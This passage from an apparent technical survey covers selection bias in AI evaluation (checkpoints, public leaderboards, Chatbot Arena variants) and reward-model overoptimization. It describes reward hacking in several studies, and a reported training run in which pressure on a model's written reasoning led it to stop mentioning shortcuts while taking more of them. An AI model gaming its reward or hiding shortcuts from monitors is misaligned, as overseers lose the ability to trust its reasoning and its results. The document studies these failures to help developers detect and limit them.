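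Ben-Haim explores an alternative that uses no prior. The decision maker sets a minimum acceptable value and picks the option that can fall short of its estimate by the most standard deviations of its own noise and still reach that minimum. If the minimum is 0, option A can fall short by 2 / 1.73 = 1.2 standard deviations and option B by 1 / 0.5 = 2, so B is the safer choice. If the minimum is 0.8, A is safer because it can fall short by 0.7 standard deviations and B by only 0.4. The decision maker has to choose a minimum instead of a prior, which is easier when a budget or a contract sets it.

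### Many small choices

In the blog post *The optimizer's curse*, Gelman (2026) stresses that the curse is an over-optimistic forecast and that the decisions themselves need not be bad. This is right when the estimates are equally noisy and share a prior, but the box example shows that choosing the highest estimate can be a bad decision in other cases.

Gelman, Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu had reached a similar result independently in *Evaluation of Multilevel Decision Trees* (2007). They studied a person who faces many situations, chooses between two actions in each, and wants to know the average payoff of the whole plan. The most natural estimate takes the higher of the two estimated payoffs in each situation and averages them. This estimate is too high because the person picks the action that looks better each time.

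Averaging over more situations does not remove the overestimate. Suppose a system scores two equally good answers to each of 1,000 prompts, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1, and keeps the higher-scoring answer (best-of-n sampling with n = 2). The mean of the 1,000 winning scores will be about 0.56 too high. With a million prompts, the mean would be more precise but still 0.56 too high. A developer who trusted this mean might pay to generate second answers that bring no improvement.

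Gelman and colleagues used simulations to test two corrections: a hierarchical Bayesian model, which Smith and Winkler also use, and a parametric bootstrap. The bootstrap generates artificial data from a fitted model, repeats the choices on those data, and measures how far the naive estimate exceeds the known answer. Gelman considers Smith and Winkler's paper better than his own, partly because they argue more convincingly that the problem matters.

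### Choosing a checkpoint

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training and later choose one to use. Suppose a developer has 20 checkpoints that would all answer 70% of a certain type of question correctly, and tests each on its own random set of 500 questions. The standard error of each score is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or 2.05 percentage points. The highest of 20 independent normal errors averages 1.87 standard errors, so the highest-scoring checkpoint will score about 73.8% on average, 3.8 points above its true accuracy.

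In practice, some checkpoints are better than others. If their true accuracies vary around 70% with a standard deviation of 1 point, the top score averages 74.3%, but the checkpoint with that score has an average true accuracy of 70.8%. The checkpoint with the highest true accuracy among the 20 averages 71.9%. Testing is still worthwhile because it gains 0.8 points over a random pick, but the gain would seem five times as large if judged by the top score. The average disappointment is about 3.4 points, and the average regret is about 1.1.

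All 20 scores are equally noisy, so shrinking them toward 70% would not change which checkpoint ranks first. But shrinking could change how that checkpoint compares with a model from another training run. Suppose all 20 checkpoints have a true accuracy of 70%, and the other model, tested once, has a true accuracy of 72%. The highest of the 20 scores will usually exceed the other model's score, and a developer who switches to that checkpoint will lose 2 points of accuracy. Shrinking each score toward the average of its own training run would prevent most of these mistakes, provided the developer knows the typical accuracy of models from the other run.

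A wrong prior leaves part of the bias in place. If the developer assumes that true accuracies vary with a standard deviation of 2 points when all are 70%, the formula removes only half of the winner's excess, and the forecast is still 1.9 points too high.

The figure of 3.8 points applies when the checkpoints' results are independent, but developers usually test all checkpoints on the same questions. An unusually easy set of questions raises every score together, so it does not affect which checkpoint wins. If the results of any two checkpoints on the same question have a correlation of r, the expected disappointment is multiplied by √(1 − r). It falls to about 2.7 points at a correlation of 0.5 and 1.2 points at 0.9. At a correlation of 0.5, any two checkpoints both answer 59.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 49% if their results were independent. Checkpoints from a single run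 tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, so the true figure is probably well below 3.8. An easy or hard set of questions can still make the winner's score too high or too low, but on average this adds no bias.

The simplest way to get an unbiased score for the winner is to test it again on new questions that played no part in the selection. Making the original test larger also reduces the overstatement, but halving it takes about four times as many questions.

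### How much public leaderboards overstate

The same bias affects public leaderboards, where many models compete on one set of tasks. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates its size on 14 benchmarks with the m-out-of-N bootstrap, which needs no prior. For SWE-bench Verified, which tests models and the software around them on 500 programming tasks, the method draws 268 tasks at random, with repeats allowed, and ranks all the entries on this sample. It then records how far the winner's score on the sample exceeds its score on all 500 tasks. After 5,000 draws, it averages the excess and multiplies it by √(268 / 500), because smaller samples are noisier. Each draw keeps all entries' results on a task together, which preserves the correlation between them. Drawing fewer than 500 tasks keeps the method from treating narrow leads, which may be luck, as real differences.

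The researchers used a February 2026 snapshot of the leaderboard with 173 entries. Two entries tied for first place at 79.2%, and the method lowered both scores by 0.9 points to 78.3%. The third entry fell from 78.8% to 78.2%, so the lead shrank from 0.4 points to 0.1. The top score rose 13 times during 2025, and 7 of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

If 173 equally good entries had each attempted a different set of 500 tasks, the overstatement would have been nearly 5 points. The estimate is much lower because most entries were clearly worse than the leaders and all attempted the same tasks. Results on other benchmarks varied widely, and the smallest tests had the largest corrections. The last column below counts the entries that the researchers could not clearly separate from the leader.

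| Benchmark | Tasks | Entries | Correction to the top score (points) | Entries in the leading group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 3.86 | 19 |
| Tau2 Airline | 50 | 7 | 3.07 | 5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 0.90 | 13 |
| WildBench v2 | 988 | 63 | 0.09 | 2 |

To check the correction, Xu and colleagues randomly split each benchmark's tasks in half 200 times, picked the winner on one half and scored it again on the other. The average overstatement before the correction was 2.38 points, and the remaining error after it was 0.73 points. Overstatement is about 1.4 times as large on half a benchmark as on the whole. In simulations based on SWE-bench Verified, with known true scores, the correction cut the winner's average bias from 1.41 to 0.21 points. The typical error on an individual winner fell much less, from 1.97 to 1.55, because correcting for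 average luck does not remove the variation in luck from one winner to the next. Xu and colleagues add that the method can overcorrect when the true differences are about as large as the noise, and that it does not address other problems, such as models having been trained on the test questions.

Selection can also happen before a model reaches a leaderboard. Developers often try many prompts or program settings on benchmark questions and report the best score. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes fixing the shortlist of candidates before testing them on questions that the search did not use. Its procedure, SIREN, repeatedly splits these new questions in two, weights the candidates by their scores on one part, and measures their weighted average performance on the other. In experiments with 11 open-weight models, the winner's score could be too optimistic,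 and reporting it could change the conclusion about whether a tuned prompt was better than the default.

SIREN's main experiments estimate something close to the average performance of the whole shortlist, not the performance of the single winning prompt, because their weighting rule gives a candidate that scores 0.8 only about 1.1 times the weight of one that scores 0.7. A developer who plans to deploy only the winner would get a more relevant figure by testing that prompt on new questions.

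### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

A company that privately tests 20 or more versions of a model and publishes only the best score has more chances to be lucky than a competitor with one submission. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Chatbot Arena allowed this. Between January and March 2025, they collected 5,864 comparisons from the site and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They identified 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which also submits models to the site.

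In their simulation, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points on the Arena scale, although a summary box in the same paper gives about 100 points for 10 variants. In another simulation, a company with a weaker family of models could overtake one with a stronger family by testing several variants while the stronger company submitted only one.

The researchers also submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

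LMArena, which runs the site, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It wrote that its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any company could submit as many variants as the site had capacity for. It also pointed out that the two identical copies' margins of error overlap. By its analysis, testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes each raises the best score by only about 11 points, and this advantage disappears as new votes arrive.

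The operators' technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the simulation mixes two sources of gain: real differences between variants, and luck. Finding the best variant is part of a benchmark's purpose, so only the gain from luck is a bias. This is a sound objection to treating all 50 points as overstatement. The note also objects that the simulation drew scores directly from a bell curve instead of simulating votes, but Singh and colleagues' paper now describes a simulation that generates votes and fits the Bradley-Terry formula to them.

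The test with identical copies avoids the first objection because any difference between their scores is luck. If the reported margins of about 21 points are 95% intervals, each score has a standard error of about 11 points, and two identical copies should differ by about 12 on average. A difference of 17 is therefore unremarkable, as LMArena argued. But ordinary noise is enough to cause the optimizer's curse, and at this level the best of 27 identical copies would score roughly 20 points too high. LMArena's figure of 11 points for 50 variants implies a standard error of about 5, which would require four or five times as many votes. The two sides' results are therefore compatible, and the size of the bias depends mainly on how many votes each variant has when the company chooses.

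New votes remove the bias only gradually if the old ones still count. If a variant won with 3,000 votes and then receives 3,000 more, half of its lucky excess remains in the combined score. Dropping the votes from before the selection would remove the bias at once, but the score would be noisier for a while.

Singh and colleagues recommended that LMArena permanently publish every variant's score and limit how many variants a company can test at once, for example to three. LMArena instead promised that if it had tested more than 10 models in parallel before a release, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes. The current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets companies test several unreleased variants and receive the results privately. Arena marks the score of any model tested this way as preliminary until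 "enough fresh votes" have come in after its release, but the policy does not give a number.

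## Overoptimization: selecting or training against a reward model

The optimizer's curse makes the forecast for the chosen option too high, but that option can still be the best choice. Overoptimization, in which the ground truth reward stalls or falls while the proxy reward rises, makes the decision itself worse. Whether overoptimization occurs depends largely on which outputs the reward model misjudges and by how much, but held-out accuracy measures only how often the model ranks pairs correctly.

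### Best-of-n with ordinary noise

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* analyzes a simple case in which the proxy reward equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions. Let c be the correlation between proxy and true reward across the policy's outputs. Then

c² = variance of true reward / (variance of true reward + variance of noise)

A test comparison draws two outputs, and the reward model ranks them correctly if the difference in proxy reward has the same sign as the difference in true reward. These two differences also have a correlation of c. The paper calculates the probability that the signs match numerically, but a geometric argument gives an exact formula.

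Scale both differences to a standard deviation of 1. If x and y are independent standard normal variables, we can write the true difference as x and the proxy difference as cx + √(1 − c²)y. The point (x, y) is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The true difference changes sign along one line through the origin and the proxy difference along another, and the angle between the lines is arccos(c). The signs disagree only in the two opposite wedges between the lines, which cover a share arccos(c)/π of all directions. Therefore

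accuracy = 1 − arccos(c)/π = 1/2 + arcsin(c)/π

The square of the correlation, c², is the share of the apparent gain that is real. If both rewards average zero, an output with proxy reward r has an expected true reward of c²r, where c² is the shrinkage multiplier from the previous section. Best-of-n selects on proxy reward alone, so the same multiplier applies to its winner. The gains below are for best-of-16, in standard deviations of the true reward.

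| Accuracy | Correlation c | Real share c² | Apparent gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.45 | 0.21 | 3.89 | 0.80 |
| 75% | 0.71 | 0.50 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 85% | 0.89 | 0.79 | 1.98 | 1.57 |

The least accurate reward model produces the largest apparent gain because noise spreads its scores more widely, but its true gain is the smallest. A reward model that ranked every pair correctly would produce a true gain of 1.77, so the regret is about 0.97 at 65% accuracy and 0.19 at 85%.

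Perfect accuracy is optimal for best-of-n even if we don't assume normal noise. If the reward model ranks every pair of outputs correctly, the highest-scoring of any n outputs is also the best, whatever the scale of the scores. Training speed, however, also depends on reward variance, which is how much the scores differ across the policy's likely outputs.

In the normal-noise model, drawing more samples always raises the expected true reward, but in experiments it does not always do so. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* trained ten reward models on the same data with different shares of the labels flipped, then used each in turn as the simulated ground truth for the others, drawing up to 1,280 answers per prompt. When the ground truth was the model trained on unflipped labels, the true reward hardly fell as the number of answers grew. When it was a model trained with 15% of the labels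 flipped, the true reward declined noticeably for nearly all the proxies, although accuracies were similar in the two cases.

### Rare errors that win the selection

Suppose 1% of a policy's outputs are bad but get the top score, and the reward model ranks all the others perfectly. The reward model misranks a pair only when one output is bad and the other is good, which happens with probability 2 × 0.01 × 0.99, or 1.98%, so its pairwise accuracy is about 98%. Under the normal-noise model, that accuracy would mean that 99.6% of the apparent gain is real.

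Best-of-n picks a bad output whenever the n samples include at least one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ. Suppose the good outputs' true values have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each bad output has a true value of −5.

| n | Chance of picking a bad output | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | −0.05 |
| 8 | 8% | 0.93 |
| 16 | 15% | 0.76 |
| 100 | 63% | −2.25 |

The average true value peaks at n = 8, and by n = 40 it is lower than if the system had shown the first answer it drew. If the flaw were rarer, the same problem would appear at a larger n. If one output in 1,000 were bad, pairwise accuracy would be 99.8%, but best-of-1,000 would again pick a bad output 63% of the time.

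Very large errors can undo the benefit of selection even if they are unrelated to quality. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study a proxy that is the sum of true quality and an independent error. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

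Kwa and colleagues study what happens when a system accepts only outputs that score above a rising threshold, which resembles best-of-n with growing n. If the score's error is heavy-tailed and true quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, the average quality of the accepted outputs falls back to the average of all outputs, because extremely high scores almost always come from extreme errors. If the error has a very light tail, as a normal distribution does, and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of the accepted outputs grows without limit.

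Errors that are independent of true value can make selection useless but not harmful on average. For a given error, a higher true value can only improve an output's chance of being selected, so the selected output is on average at least as good as a random one. Best-of-n does worse than a random pick only if the reward model tends to overrate bad outputs in particular, as in the 1% example.

### What the initial policy covers

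Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, derive limits on best-of-n without assuming a particular distribution of errors. They measure a reward model by ε, its root-mean-square error on the initial policy's outputs. They also use a coverage coefficient C, which is large when the initial policy rarely produces good answers. If the policy used for comparison always gives one ideal answer, C is 1 divided by the initial policy's probability of giving it.

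With rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, and leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor, their bound is

regret of best-of-n ≤ C/n + ε√n

The first term falls as n grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer. The second term rises because best-of-n can make an output up to n times as likely. An output must appear among the n samples to win, and the chance of that is at most n times its initial probability. The average squared error on the winners can therefore be up to n times the average on ordinary outputs. With ε = 0.05, the second term is 0.2 for n = 16 and reaches 1 for n = 400, where the bound guarantees nothing.

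Huang and colleagues prove that the regret can grow this way. Even with the best choice of n, it can be proportional to ε to the power 2/3, which is 0.046 for ε = 0.01, ignoring constant factors. They also show that no selection method can guarantee a regret below ε√C/4. With ε = 0.05 and C = 100, every method has a regret of at least 0.125 in some case. The developer can lower this limit by improving the reward model or by starting from a policy that gives good answers more often.

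Their alternative to best-of-n, inference-time pessimism, comes within a constant factor of this limit. It draws n answers and uses their scores to set a threshold. It then goes through another set of answers and accepts each with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the threshold. A parameter β caps how much more likely any answer can become. With β = 0.1, the cap is roughly tenfold, so outputs that made up 1% of the initial distribution would reach about 10% at most, however large n is.

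In a test on grade-school math problems, increasing n in best-of-n first raised the share of correct answers and then lowered it, while the pessimistic method's share did not decline as n grew. The pessimistic method still requires the developer to choose β, and the ideal value depends on C and ε, which the developer usually does not know. Huang and colleagues found that good performance depended on β, but that β was easier to tune than n.

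### Ensembles

Another form of pessimism uses several reward models and ranks each output by its lowest score, or subtracts a penalty when the scores differ. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) cites evidence that pessimistic adjustments and ensembles can reduce overoptimization. In the 1% example, suppose five reward models each overrate a different 1% of outputs, chosen independently. An output's lowest score would be too high only if all five models overrated it, which has a probability of one in ten billion.

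The benefit is much smaller if the models share weaknesses. Suppose that half of the 1% of outputs that fool each model fool all five. Then 0.5% of outputs fool every model, and best-of-100 still picks a bad output 39% of the time. Adding more models with the same weakness would not lower this figure. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) cites research showing that reward models make correlated errors if they share the same pretraining, the initial phase of learning from large amounts of text. Training several copies of one model on the same preferences is the cheapest way to build an ensemble, but those copies are also likely to have the most errors in common.

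A pessimistic penalty for disagreement among reward models also lowers the scores of good but unfamiliar answers, because the models disagree about those too. It therefore favors answers similar to those in the training data. Pessimism is most useful where a bad answer would do much more harm than a missed improvement.

### Why training goes further than selection

Best-of-n can only choose among n outputs from the initial policy. Training is not limited in this way because each update builds on the last, so an output that was once too rare to appear in a test set can become the policy's usual answer.

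*Correlated Proxies* (2024) therefore defines reward hacking relative to a base policy. A proxy is a score that correlates with true reward under that policy, and reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy gives less true reward than the base policy did. In one example, traffic control, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes under typical human driving, but a policy trained to maximize average speed earned less true reward than human driving did.

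Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a low expected error on the data distribution is compatible with high regret after training. A simplified version of the argument for a single prompt, with true rewards and scores between 0 and 1, has five steps:

1. The developer measures the average gap between score and true reward over the data distribution.
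2. Some bad policy produces only outputs that together make up 1% of this distribution.
3. A reward model scores every other output exactly right but gives these outputs a score of 1.
4. The error is at most 1 on 1% of the data and zero elsewhere, so the average error is at most 0.01.
5. No policy can earn a higher score than the bad one, so training that maximizes the score can end there. The regret is then the full difference between the best policy and the bad one.

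The same construction works for any average error above zero, as long as some bad policy's outputs are rare enough in the data. It shows that this failure is possible but doesn't show how often it happens. A real reward model may not have such a flaw, and even if it does, training may not produce a policy that exploits it.

Fluri and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently low expected error does guarantee low regret. If every output has a probability of at least p in the data, an average error of ε means that the error on any single output is at most ε/p. By the bound in the earlier section on decision loss, the regret is then at most 2ε/p. For language models, no achievable average error is low enough to make this bound useful. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens, so p is at most about 10⁻⁴⁷⁰.

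### What a KL penalty can repair

When training includes a KL penalty with coefficient β, the policy that maximizes the penalized score has a simple form:

new probability ∝ initial probability × exp(score / β)

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three outputs, which the initial policy produces with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%. Their true acceptabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, partly because it responds to an irrelevant feature. Score and acceptability have a correlation of 0.88 under the initial policy, yet the worst output has the highest score. The formula gives the following policies.

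| Policy | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Average score | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Trained with β = 0.05 | 89% | 5% | 5% | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| Trained with β = 0.005 | 31% | 0% | 69% | 0.63 | 0.55 |

With the larger β, training mostly replaces the mediocre second output with the good first one. With the smaller β, it also replaces the first output with the third. The worst of the three policies has the highest average score, so the developer cannot use the score to choose β.

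The KL penalty protects best against reward-model errors on outputs that the initial policy almost never produces. Moving all the probability to outputs that initially had a probability of 1% produces a KL divergence of ln(100), or 4.6. For outputs with a probability of one in a million, the divergence is 13.8. Because the divergence grows slowly, an error on outputs that are 10,000 times rarer needs only three times the score advantage to be worth exploiting. Fluri and colleagues prove that a reward model with low error can still lead to high regret under the kind of regularization used in RLHF.

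Kwa and colleagues show that heavy-tailed scores can make the KL penalty completely ineffective. Suppose the initial policy's score exceeds t with probability 1/t². A new policy that raises this probability to 10/t gains at least about 10 points of average score. Its KL divergence from the initial policy is about 0.08 for t = 1,000 and about 0.00015 for t = 1,000,000. The policy can therefore gain a large average score with very little divergence by very rarely producing an output with an enormous score, while its true quality stays about the same. If the initial probability is e⁻ᵗ instead, raising it to 10/t requires a divergence of about 10 at either value of t.

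Kwa and colleagues prove the opposite for independent errors with light tails. If true quality has no upper limit, it grows without limit as β approaches zero. They also examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, using tens of thousands of random or model-written texts and a search for texts with unusually high scores. The scores looked mostly light-tailed. The highest-scoring text that the search found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a divergence of 13.35 and raise the average score by only about 0.02. This makes the extreme failure unlikely for those two models, but it does not rule out ordinary overoptimization because, as they acknowledge, real errors are probably not independent of quality.

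A small divergence also does not guarantee good behavior. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model trained with GRPO to answer legal questions. Between steps 15 and 45, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. The logged KL divergence at step 45 was only about 0.007, although such logs often give an average per token, which would make the divergence of whole answers much larger. On 320 other examples, the trained model got 141 wrong that the original had got right, and got only 4 right that the original had got wrong. Its answers had become longer and contained more citations and legal jargon.

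Stopping early limits the shift more directly. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tests a cautious stopping rule in simulated environments. In every case, the rule kept the true reward from falling, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the size and type of environment. The loss was smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward. A developer who stops early because the reward model might be wrong therefore loses some reward even when the reward model is right.

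### The first measured curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first systematic measurements of how true reward changes with optimization. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the simulated ground truth and had it label 100,000 comparisons. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, then optimized policies based on GPT-3 against the proxies.

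They plotted the true reward R against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. Two formulas fitted the results:

best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model and the method. The constant a describes the initial benefit of optimization, and b describes how quickly errors reduce it. For best-of-n, the true reward peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1).

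Best-of-n has a KL divergence of ln(n) − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000, where the divergence is about 10. However, the test used the same kind of model and task.

Larger proxies and more training data led to higher true rewards and less overoptimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. Changing the policy's size made less difference. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but its true reward peaked at almost the same divergence.

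Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement, so KL divergence can't be used to compare how much different methods have optimized. In these experiments, a KL penalty had the same effect on the true reward as stopping early, and did not give a better policy at any given divergence. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on the training settings.

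Normally distributed noise alone cannot explain the curves, because it would make true reward rise steadily with proxy reward. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers are usually better in that data, the reward model may give ever higher scores to answers that are already too long. Gao and colleagues had seen optimized policies write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

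*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, a later paper, notes that true reward also rises and then falls in direct preference optimization. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, calls this pattern remarkably consistent across alignment methods and model sizes. Gao and colleagues, however, fitted their formulas to one family of models with a reward model as the judge, so a developer cannot use the constants to decide when to stop a different run.

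### Retraining on fresh outputs

Retraining the reward model during the run addresses the distribution shift. The developer pauses training, collects labels on the current policy's outputs, trains a new reward model and continues. More of the labels then fall on the errors that training has made more common. In the 1% example, 1,000 outputs from the initial policy contain about 10 bad ones. If training has raised the share of bad outputs to 63%, another 1,000 contain about 630.

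Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit. If k rounds each cover an equal part of the total distance d, and a and b stay the same throughout, the final true reward is

R = d(a − b·ln d + b·ln k)

Retraining therefore adds b·d·ln(k). Two rounds add 0.69·b·d, four add 1.39·b·d and eight add 2.08·b·d. Each doubling adds the same amount, so each extra round adds less than the one before. The constant a does not change, so this kind of retraining does not remove the loss due to ordinary noise.

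This was a calculation based on two simplifying assumptions, and Gao and colleagues did not test it. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* reports that Wolf and colleagues found in 2025 that repeated rounds do reduce overoptimization, with diminishing gains. The early rounds therefore help most, and a developer with a fixed labeling budget has reason to spend some of it after training has begun. But fresh labels can only correct errors that the labelers notice. If the labelers share the reward model's bias toward confident or well-formatted answers, retraining will reinforce that bias.

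Two recent methods apply the correction more continuously. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* adds random checks against a simulated ground truth to the reward during training, and reports that frequent checks curb the part of the proxy reward that doesn't correspond to true reward. This method needs a trustworthy source of checks. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. It gives the reward model access to the policy's internal activations, which differ markedly between exploitative and normal answers, so that the scores can adapt as the policy changes. This approach depends on exploitative answers remaining recognizable.

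### A robot that opens the wrong drawer

In the usual account of overoptimization, the true reward eventually falls, and a developer who tracks it can stop the run. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CRITICHACK*, found a case in which the main measure of success rose throughout while a specific failure also grew. They trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of several, using scores from Robometer, a reward model that judges attempts from camera images. They recorded actual outcomes from the simulator, which Robometer could not access.

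| Outcome | Before training | Change with Robometer (points) | Change with a true completion signal (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | +10.2 | +13.9 |
| Opened the wrong drawer | 14.1% | +10.9 | +1.6 |

The control run used the same robot and training method but took its reward from the simulator, so the increase in wrong-drawer failures came from Robometer's scores. The increase also appeared on a physical robot. In 120 trials per condition, wrong-drawer failures occurred in 8.3% of trials before training, 24.2% after training with Robometer and 10.0% after training with the completion signal.

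Robometer had passed an accuracy test on the initial policy's attempts. Given a random success and a random failure, it scored the success higher 85% of the time. But most failures were attempts that achieved little, which are easy to recognize. When the failure was a wrong-drawer attempt, Robometer scored the success higher only 54% of the time, which is close to guessing, compared with about 91% for all other failures. Wrong-drawer attempts made up only about 17% of failures, so the weighted average was still about 85% (0.17 × 54% + 0.83 × 91%).

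The formula for the KL-regularized policy explains why training made wrong-drawer failures more common even though Robometer scored successes slightly higher. When β is large, exp(score/β) is close to 1 + score/β, so a type of outcome becomes more common if its average score is above the average of all attempts. Successes averaged 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures 0.61, while the overall average was 0.32. Both therefore became more common, replacing lower-scoring attempts.

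Luo and colleagues turned this into a check that a developer can run before training. The developer collects about 120 to 500 attempts from the initial policy, labels the outcomes, and tests whether the failure scores higher on average than the attempts it would replace. The check predicted the result in all nine of their studies, and they made seven of the predictions before training. In one of three versions of a block-stacking task, it predicted that the robot would stack the wrong block more often, and the rate rose from 20% to 69%. In the other two, the rate fell to zero, also as predicted.

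Nine studies on two robot tasks are a narrow basis for a general rule, and the check only works for a failure that someone has thought to define. Still, the check takes much less work than a training run, which used 5,040 attempts, and it tests the reward model on the outputs that training will start from instead of on a fixed benchmark.

Gentler training would not have solved the problem, because wrong-drawer failures increased from the first checkpoints onward. An ensemble might not have helped either. A second reward model, RoboReward-8B, gave both successes and wrong-drawer failures an average score of 0.95, compared with 0.79 overall, and training with it also increased these failures. Combining the two models pessimistically would probably still have scored wrong-drawer attempts well above average.

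The remedy that worked was to change the images the reward model scored. After each attempt, the researchers returned every object not named in the instruction to its original place in the simulator, rendered the images again and had Robometer score those. A robot that opened the wrong drawer then appeared to have done nothing. Success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9, almost the same as with the completion signal. This method needs no labels, but it needs a simulator that can reset individual objects, and it has no obvious equivalent for a written answer.

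### Training on written reasoning

Training can also make a monitoring signal less reliable. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to detect shortcuts that earn reward without doing the task properly. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng (2026) quotes in a LessWrong post, describes a training run that acted directly on the model's written reasoning.

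The run was small and not part of any production model. During training, terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the solution features track the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end. The number mentioned in the reasoning would have fallen from 89 to 80, and the number left unmentioned would have risen from 11 to 46. A developer who counted only the terms in the reasoning would have seen a 61% improvement, even though the total number of shortcuts had risen.

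In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which Google takes as evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the decline. This was one small run, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. Using several monitors to read the same reasoning would not have solved the problem, because they would all have lacked the same evidence. Keeping training pressure off the reasoning preserves that evidence, but the developer must still check the solutions to discourage shortcuts.

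## Why an accurate reward model can train a policy slowly

Held-out accuracy doesn't measure how far apart a reward model's scores are. Best-of-n needs only the order of the scores, but policy gradient training also depends on the distances between them, because an answer that scores far above the average changes the policy more than one that scores slightly above it. A reward model can therefore rank every pair correctly but score the answers so close together that training barely changes the policy.

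### Four outputs and three sets of scores

Suppose a policy produces four outputs with a probability of 25% each. Every output has an adjustable number, its logit, and its probability is proportional to exp(logit). To raise the average score, policy gradient training changes each logit in proportion to

probability × (score − average score)

The table compares three hypothetical reward models. Its last row gives the average true value after one update that adds this quantity to each logit. The average is zero before the update.

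| | True value | Exact scores | Compressed scores | One-winner scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.009 | 1 |
| Output B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.003 | 0.01 |
| Output C | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.003 | 0.02 |
| Output D | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.009 | 0.03 |
| Accuracy | | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Variance of the scores | | 0.45 | 0.000045 | 0.18 |
| Average true value after one update | | 0.112 | 0.001 | 0.058 |

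With the exact scores, the logit of output A rises by 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225, and its probability goes from 25% to 30.9%. The compressed scores are 100 times smaller, so the logit rises by 0.00225 and the probability reaches only 25.06%. The one-winner scores rank B, C and D in reverse order, but training with them still makes about half as much progress as training with the exact scores, because they clearly separate the best output from the rest.

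Without a KL penalty, training on the compressed scores takes 100 times as long as training on the exact scores but reaches the same final policy. Adding a penalty makes the final policies differ. With a coefficient β of 0.05, the formula in the previous section implies that training on the exact scores would move nearly all the probability to output A, while training on the compressed scores would never raise A's probability above 29.7%.

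### Reward variance and the minimum training time

For a given prompt, policy and reward model, Razin and colleagues define the reward variance as the average squared distance between an output's score and the average score, over outputs drawn from the policy. It also equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two independently drawn outputs. Each output counts in proportion to its probability under the policy, so a reward model whose scores differ only among outputs the policy almost never produces has a reward variance near zero.

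They prove a lower bound on training time. For the average reward on a prompt to rise by a chosen amount, training must last at least

K × (average reward variance)^(−1/3)

where the average covers the initial policy's outputs on all training prompts. K depends on the size of the rise, the KL coefficient, the maximum length of an answer and how strongly the policy's parameters affect its outputs. If the reward variance falls by a factor of 1,000, the minimum time grows by a factor of 10. The bound holds for the ground truth reward as well as for the proxy.

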